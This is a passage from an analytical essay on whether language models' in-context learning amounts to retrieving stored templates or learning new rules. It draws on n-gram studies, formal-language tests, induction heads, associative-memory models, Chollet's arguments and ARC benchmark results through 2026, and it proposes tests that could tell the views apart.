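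| Rules available, with up to seven tokens | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| A single fixed rule, based on the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text | 56.6% |
| Any recent sequence | 65.5% |
| Any recent sequence, with some tokens dropped | 71.0% |
| The same, with wildcards | 77.9% |

A match in 78 per cent of cases is high, considering that the model's top prediction was the actual next token only 69.6 per cent of the time. A large share of this model's predictions therefore resemble patterns in the statistics of its training text.

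The figure overstates how well n-gram rules predict the model. The largest set contains 378 rules, and the search uses the model's answer to pick one. Only the fixed rule makes its prediction in advance, and it agrees with the model 57 per cent of the time. Nguyen therefore calls his rules a description of the predictions rather than an explanation. Agreement on the top token also doesn't show that the model stores n-gram counts, since any good predictor will often choose the same likely word.

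Nguyen explicitly excludes in-context learning from his analysis. His rules use counts from the training text only, whereas an n-gram head uses counts from the prompt. His results therefore support the retrieval view for ordinary predictions in simple stories, but he didn't test it on prompts that introduce a new pattern.

### New rules in unfamiliar symbols

To rule out the use of stored content, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 items made of random numbers, each labeled according to its side of a random linear boundary. No text could have contained the boundary, so the models had to infer it from the prompt. With 20 examples and two numbers per item, both models did about as well as logistic regression. With more numbers per item, their accuracy fell faster than that of standard methods. At eight numbers per item, GPT-4 improved steadily with more examples, while GPT-3.5 barely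 improved. With 200 examples, GPT-4 matched a method that copies the label of the most similar example, but it still did worse than logistic regression.

This is direct evidence that GPT-4 can learn something new from a prompt. It also shows how far a pretrained model can fall short of the small transformers that Garg and colleagues trained specifically on linear functions. GPT-4's accuracy could come from crudely matching similar examples, and the test doesn't show which method it used.

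de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested a wider range of rules with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all released in 2024 or earlier. Most of his nine tasks ask whether a string of symbols obeys a formal rule. The prompts contained up to 100 examples and used as little natural language in the data as possible. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter also gave 5 per cent of the items the wrong label, so a model that truly learned the task could score at most 95 per cent, while a model that had memorised the test items might score higher. In the table below, the averages for stack operations and reversal cover fewer than four models, because some models ran out of tokens on those tasks.

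| Task | Average accuracy of the models with the best type of prompt | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Does the string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 72% |
| Do these moves lead through the maze? | 63% | not tested |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 72% |

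The first and fourth tasks belong to the same formal class, since a machine with a fixed number of states can solve both, but the models' accuracy on them differed by 31 percentage points. Accuracy also fell as the test items became less like the examples, most steeply for chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but that it is not robust and has limited ability to generalise across tasks.

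De Wynter's standard for robust learning requires low error on any distribution of test items, whereas the usual definition in learning theory tests a learner on the distribution its examples came from. The conventional methods in his comparison also got worse on unfamiliar distributions, except on the task of counting zeros, so most of them would fail his standard too. They were also trained on 2,000 items, while the language models had at most 100 examples. The results still count against the idea that a pretrained model can learn any simple rule from examples, at least for these models. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, which he expects to do better but remain brittle and inconsistent.

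He also replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started low but approached that of ordinary prompts as the number of examples grew, so the models did not need familiar wording to find the task. In another variation, which he tried only on GPT-4o, average accuracy was at least as high when every example in the prompt had a negative label. A boundary is hard to learn from examples on only one side of it, so part of the accuracy probably came from the instructions or from training.

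Counting zeros, reversing a string and operating a stack are standard computer science exercises, and text about them is common, so the tasks can be familiar to a model even when the symbols are new. De Wynter's design can rule out stored answers to particular strings, but a model could still retrieve a stored procedure for reversal and apply it to new symbols. This could explain the uneven scores, because a model might have learned some procedures better than others. The scores could also reflect a limit on how much a model can compute without writing out steps, since most of the prompts asked for an answer alone and some rules need more sequential steps than others. Telling these explanations apart would require tasks whose rules, as well as symbols, are absent from the training text.

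## Whether these mechanisms refute template retrieval

A model can apply a familiar procedure to symbols it has never seen. Supporters of the template retrieval view can still call this retrieval, while critics see it as a counterexample. Induction heads are the critics' clearest case, because researchers know what such a head computes and can ensure its inputs are new.

### The argument from copying

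The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that only looked up texts, facts or word sequences stored in training could not reliably continue a sequence that is absent from its training data.
2. Language models reliably continue such sequences when a prompt starts to repeat a run of random tokens, and induction circuits do the copying.
3. Therefore, language models do more than look up stored texts, facts or word sequences.

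Kambhampati claims only approximate lookup, so the first premise has to hold for that too. The stored text most similar to a run of random tokens would share only a few tokens with it, so the token that comes next in the stored text would match the next one in the run only by chance. With 65,536 equally likely tokens, that would happen about once in 65,536 tries.

Both behaviour and ablation support the second premise. Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random tokens in models of many sizes. When Feucht and colleagues ablated such heads in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense tokens but could still translate. The argument therefore refutes the view that language models only retrieve stored content.

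### The stored-program reply

A defender of template retrieval can accept this conclusion and reply that the induction circuit is itself a stored program. Training put it in the weights, and the prompt only supplies its inputs. This is consistent with Chollet's division of a prompt into a program key and program inputs, which does not require the inputs to be familiar.

Chollet has also said that he counts general procedures as memory. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a child who can solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, while a model that does the same has only memorised it. Chollet answered that people who learn to add also memorise a program and reapply it. He distinguished two senses of "reasoning". In the first, a system finds a suitable template in memory, inserts the new values and runs it. In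 the second, which he calls on-the-fly program synthesis, no stored template fits, so the system has to build a new program from pieces of existing ones. He argued that language models are largely limited to the first. A model's ability to continue a run of random tokens does not contradict that claim.

Critics can answer that a program that accepts any input is simply an algorithm, and that if running an algorithm on new data counts as retrieval, then a pocket calculator retrieves its answers. Defenders who use "retrieval" this broadly can no longer predict that models fail on unfamiliar content, which was the prediction that made their view testable.

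One of Chollet's examples depends on that prediction. A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "fdw" with a shift of three and "ljc" with a shift of nine. Chollet told Patel that language models can handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but fail at nine because they have memorised specific cases instead of the general algorithm. He cited no measurements. If the model had stored a program that accepts any shift, we would have no reason to expect this failure. A defender who uses the broad notion of a stored program to explain success and the narrow one to explain failure therefore needs to say in advance which applies.

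The cipher is also a weak test. There are only 25 possible shifts of 26 letters, so a model could succeed at all of them by memorising 650 letter pairs. Failure at a shift of nine would not prove memorisation either. Chollet assumes that the size of the shift does not affect the difficulty, which is true for a program that adds a number to each letter's position. But a model that counts along the alphabet one letter at a time has more chances to make a mistake with a shift of nine than with a shift of three.

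But the defender of template retrieval has given up less than this reply implies. If models retrieve stored programs, a model should still fail, or apply the nearest rule it has, when no stored program fits the prompt. Copying random tokens can't test this prediction, because repetition is one of the most common patterns in text, so a model would likely have a stored program for it.

### Copying, regression and translation

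Chollet's picture also implies that the prompt selects a program from among many. This makes it possible to check how well the picture fits particular tasks:

| Task | Supplied by the prompt | Supplied by the weights | Does the prompt select a procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | The tokens and their order | A rule for matching and copying | No, the head runs at every position |
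| Regression in a model trained only on linear functions | The examples | An approximation to least squares | No, the model has learned only one procedure |
| Translating a familiar word into French | The word, and examples that show the task | The word's meaning and its French equivalent | Yes |

Template retrieval adds little to an explanation of copying. An induction head computes its attention at every position of every prompt, so it runs without first being retrieved. The circuit retrieves a token from the prompt rather than a stored template.

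Both sides can overstate what the regression results show. Garg and colleagues' transformer predicted new functions too accurately to have been retrieving individual training functions. Saying that it retrieved a stored procedure for fitting functions adds no prediction when there is only one procedure to retrieve. Calling what the model learned an algorithm also claims too much, because the model became inaccurate when the inputs were rescaled, whereas least squares works at any scale.

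The retrieval view is more specific about regression if the stored items are individual training tasks, as in the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues show that the same architecture can work with or without retrieving such tasks, depending on its training data.

Translation fits the retrieval view best, because the examples in the prompt select a task and the French word has to come from the weights.

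Patel raised a harder case, Google's report that Gemini 1.5 could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Patel said the language was not in the training data. Chollet assumed that the model had "mined the required template" from its training data and was reusing it. If Patel was right about the data, the vocabulary can't have come from the template. The template could at most contain ways of applying grammatical rules that well-documented languages also use, such as adding a suffix or putting the verb last.

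Chollet's explanation therefore works only as a claim about stored programs, and he gave no independent evidence that the model had the right ones. One could test it by adding an artificial rule to the grammar book, such as moving the third word of every sentence to the front. If the model can only reuse templates from natural languages, it should follow the rest of the grammar but break this rule.

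### Attention as associative memory

Some researchers describe in-context learning itself as memory retrieval. An associative memory stores patterns and returns one of them when it receives a partial or noisy version. The classic model is the Hopfield network. In its modern form, with stored patterns $k_1,\dots,k_n$ and a current state $x$, the network has an energy

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta\, k_i\cdot x}$$

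where a larger $\beta$ makes the network more selective. If $\beta$ is large enough, the energy is low near the stored patterns. One gradient step of size one changes the state to

$$x \leftarrow \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i(\beta\, k_i\cdot x)\; k_i$$

This is softmax attention with $x$ as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values.

*In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (Zhao, 2023) uses Hopfield networks to describe in-context learning as contextual retrieval. *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval* (Wu, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) works out an exactly solvable version for models with one attention layer. In this version, the examples in the prompt form a conditional memory set and reshape the network's energy landscape. The paper uses this to describe how examples affect predictions in linear regression with normally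 distributed data.

Even if attention is associative memory, that memory holds the examples in the prompt, whereas the template retrieval view is about patterns stored in training. An induction head fits the associative description well, but the pairing it retrieves may be new to the model.

Training still matters because the weights determine which patterns count as similar. The lay summary of *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval* reports that in-context learning was stronger when the examples were accurate, similar to the test case and drawn from a familiar setting. The first two conditions are properties of the prompt, but familiarity depends on training.

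"Retrieval" can be too narrow a term even for how a model reads its prompt. *In-Context Denoising with One-Layer Transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) studied the task of recovering a clean pattern from a noisy one, given a prompt of related patterns. A trained attention layer took a single gradient step on an energy landscape set by the prompt, and this gave a better result than retrieving an exact token from the prompt.

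For example, suppose the prompt contains the clean values +1 and −1 equally often, and the query is a reading of 0.5 with a noise variance of 1. With $\beta = 1$, attention puts a total weight of 0.73 on +1 and 0.27 on −1, so the output is 0.46, a value that does not appear in the prompt. This blend has an expected squared error of 0.79, compared with 1.08 for returning the nearest stored value, +1.

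### Generalisation that grows out of memorisation

Another defence is that general procedures themselves come from memorisation. Patel brought up grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and, after much more training, starts to solve new ones. Chollet described this as "memorization plus regularization". In his account, the network begins with a table of inputs and outputs and simplifies it into a shorter program, which generalises better. When Patel asked whether this was just generalisation, Chollet agreed that it leads to generalisation. Turnbull and Simon similarly claim that in-context generalisation is underfitted memorising, although they place generalising before memorising in training.

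These accounts explain how a network arrives at a solution, but that doesn't make the solution a lookup. For example, addition on a clock with 97 hours has 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add. A network that has only stored a table of answers for half of them can't answer the other half. If further training turns the table into a rule for adding, the network can answer all of them, although it started by memorising. Likewise, ridge regression contains no individual training task, even if a network learns it on the way to memorising those tasks.

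A solution's origin does affect how far it can be trusted. Some of Gibson and colleagues' networks lost their general solution with further training, and the regression models did badly on unusual inputs. A defender can reasonably expect procedures learned from text to have similar limits. Researchers can test this claim about a procedure's range, and accepting it doesn't require calling every use of the procedure memorisation.

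### How much of a model's behaviour the mechanism explains

The argument from copying shows only that language models sometimes do more than look up stored content. A model could copy random tokens perfectly and still answer most questions from memory. Head ablations have given conflicting results, so it is unclear how much induction heads contribute to few-shot accuracy. Bordt and colleagues also found that GPT-4 relied partly on memorised rows when it classified items from well-known datasets.

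Defenders of template retrieval also can't conclude from one memorised dataset that a model solves all others from memory. GPT-4, for example, learned from random numbers whose labels it could not have memorised. Estimating how much retrieval contributes overall would require a representative sample of prompts, which neither random tokens nor famous datasets provide, and a way to remove stored content without making the task harder.

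### The dispute over depth of search

Chollet's case in 2024 rested mainly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test he introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids with up to ten symbols. The solver must infer how the first grid of each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of objects, counting and symmetry, but each is meant to be new. Chollet told Patel that language models can process such grids, because a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles can solve slight variations of them. He concluded that models struggle with ARC because the puzzles are unfamiliar.

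The best language-model approach at the time, by Jack Cole, scored 35 per cent with a model of only 240 million parameters. Cole trained the model on millions of generated puzzles and then fine-tuned it separately on each test puzzle. According to Chollet, it would have scored 1 or 2 per cent without that last step. He placed it at the opposite end of a spectrum from discrete program search, which tries combinations of 100 to 200 basic operations until one fits the examples. Cole's model combined millions of learned building blocks shallowly, while program search combined a small number deeply.

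This makes the difference between retrieval and synthesis a matter of degree. Patel suggested that the brain, too, must only be querying the right circuit, and Chollet agreed. The remaining dispute is over how much a language model can search when its weights are fixed and it has only the prompt to work from.

Chollet's remark about shallow search referred to Cole's fine-tuned model. He made a stronger claim about ordinary prompting, that the model learns nothing on the fly and its state doesn't adapt to the task. This is incorrect for a transformer, because its residual vectors change with the prompt. His position is more defensible as the claim that a model can adapt within a prompt, but too little to build programs very different from those it learned in training.

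The number of building blocks matters as well as the depth. With 150 basic operations, there are about 76 billion sequences of five. With a million learned programs, there are a trillion sequences of two. A large library can therefore cover many tasks with shallow combinations, and a model that has one may look more adaptable than its search makes it. But those trillion sequences may not include the one a new puzzle requires.

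Searching for a program is also different from running one. Sanford and colleagues showed that a few layers can follow a long chain of links, but in their task the operation at each link is already fixed. In an ARC puzzle, the model has to find the rule, which means rejecting candidates that fit only some of the examples. Writing out steps makes this easier, since a model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. Proofs about how long a chain a model can follow in a single pass therefore don't establish how deeply a language model can search.

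### ARC scores since 2024

Scores on ARC rose sharply after the interview, and the organisers replaced the test twice. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles of the same kind as the original, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
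| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3, within the $10,000 compute limit | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3, with 172 times the compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| 2025 | Best entry in the yearly competition | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| March 2026 | Best models at the test's launch | ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |

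Chollet changed his assessment when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 appeared. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, he credited o3 with an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". He noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In January 2025, according to Willison, he said that passing the test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" and could not come from memorised skill alone.

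He did not extend this to language models in general. According to The Decoder, he observed that GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its predecessors, reached only about 10 per cent on ARC. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He was therefore distinguishing pretrained models from systems that do additional work on each task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identified refinement loops, which repeatedly improve a candidate program for a single task, as the defining theme of the 2025 competition.

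At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, however, he returned to his earlier explanation. In Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said models struggled with the games because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and had very little ability to recombine their knowledge in new situations. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he also said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

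The improvement came within six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning state and condenses long histories. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

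The two scores measure different things. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 62.7 per cent score should be compared with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because both used the standard harness. It adds that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A system's performance on this test therefore depends heavily on how it stores and uses experience between moves.

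Astra's notes are better evidence about retrieval than its scores. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and in what order to act. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. Ideas such as "rotate" and "extend" surely came from training, but the model had to learn each game's rules by playing it. This looks like combining familiar pieces, which Chollet had said models were very bad at. ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed before publication, concluded that Astra met the test's standard for building causal models of the games, though it did not claim that Astra is AGI.

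A defender of template retrieval could still argue that Astra succeeded by training on similar games. Chollet told Fast Company that the right way to solve the games excludes training on millions of similar ones. If Astra's training included many such games, it would have needed less recombination than its scores suggest. The scores alone can't show how much it needed, but they make it hard to maintain that a system built on a language model can't adapt to unfamiliar rules.

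These results aren't evidence about induction heads, because the tests don't examine the systems' circuits. The systems also write long chains of reasoning, keep notes and learn from the outcomes of their own actions. Lengthy reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting, it scored 35.2 per cent with the standard harness. Induction heads may help such a system look up what happened after an earlier move, but nobody has shown how much of its success depends on them.

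### Predictions that separate the views

The dispute is worth continuing only where the views predict different results. On the following tests, the two forms of retrieval can be compared with program synthesis, in which the model builds a program it did not already have:

| Test | Stored-content retrieval | Stored-program retrieval | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rule, invented words | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
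| Caesar shift in a shuffled alphabet given in the prompt | Fails | Succeeds if a stored program takes the alphabet as input | Succeeds |
| New combination of familiar operations, shown only by examples | Fails | Applies the nearest stored rule | Succeeds, up to some depth |

The shuffled alphabet improves on Chollet's cipher test because 26 letters have about $4\times10^{26}$ possible orders, far too many to memorise. With a shift of one, the task is to find the letter in the list and copy the next one, which is exactly what an induction head does. Larger shifts require further lookups or some way of counting positions.

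The ordinary cipher can still help if researchers compare neighbouring shifts. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, while 12 and 14 are rare. Accuracy should peak at 13 if a model has memorised particular cases, but fall between its accuracy at 12 and at 14 if it counts along the alphabet. A model that does both would have a smaller peak at 13 and still succeed at the rarer shifts.

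To test for synthesis, a prompt could show lists of invented words and apply one rule to each, reversing the list and then dropping its last word, so that "blick fep dax" becomes "dax fep". A model that retrieves only the rule for reversal would answer "dax fep blick", whereas a model that has failed to learn the rule should make more varied mistakes. This combination is simple enough to occur in training text, so researchers would need to test longer ones, preferably on a model whose training data they can search.

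They should also give the model the same rule in words. If it follows a written description of five operations but can't infer them from examples, it can run the program but can't find it, as Chollet's claim about shallow search predicts. If it fails in both cases, the limit may lie in carrying out the steps. If accuracy falls as the combinations get longer but doesn't depend on how often they occur in the training text, the limit is in computation or search rather than a lack of stored templates.
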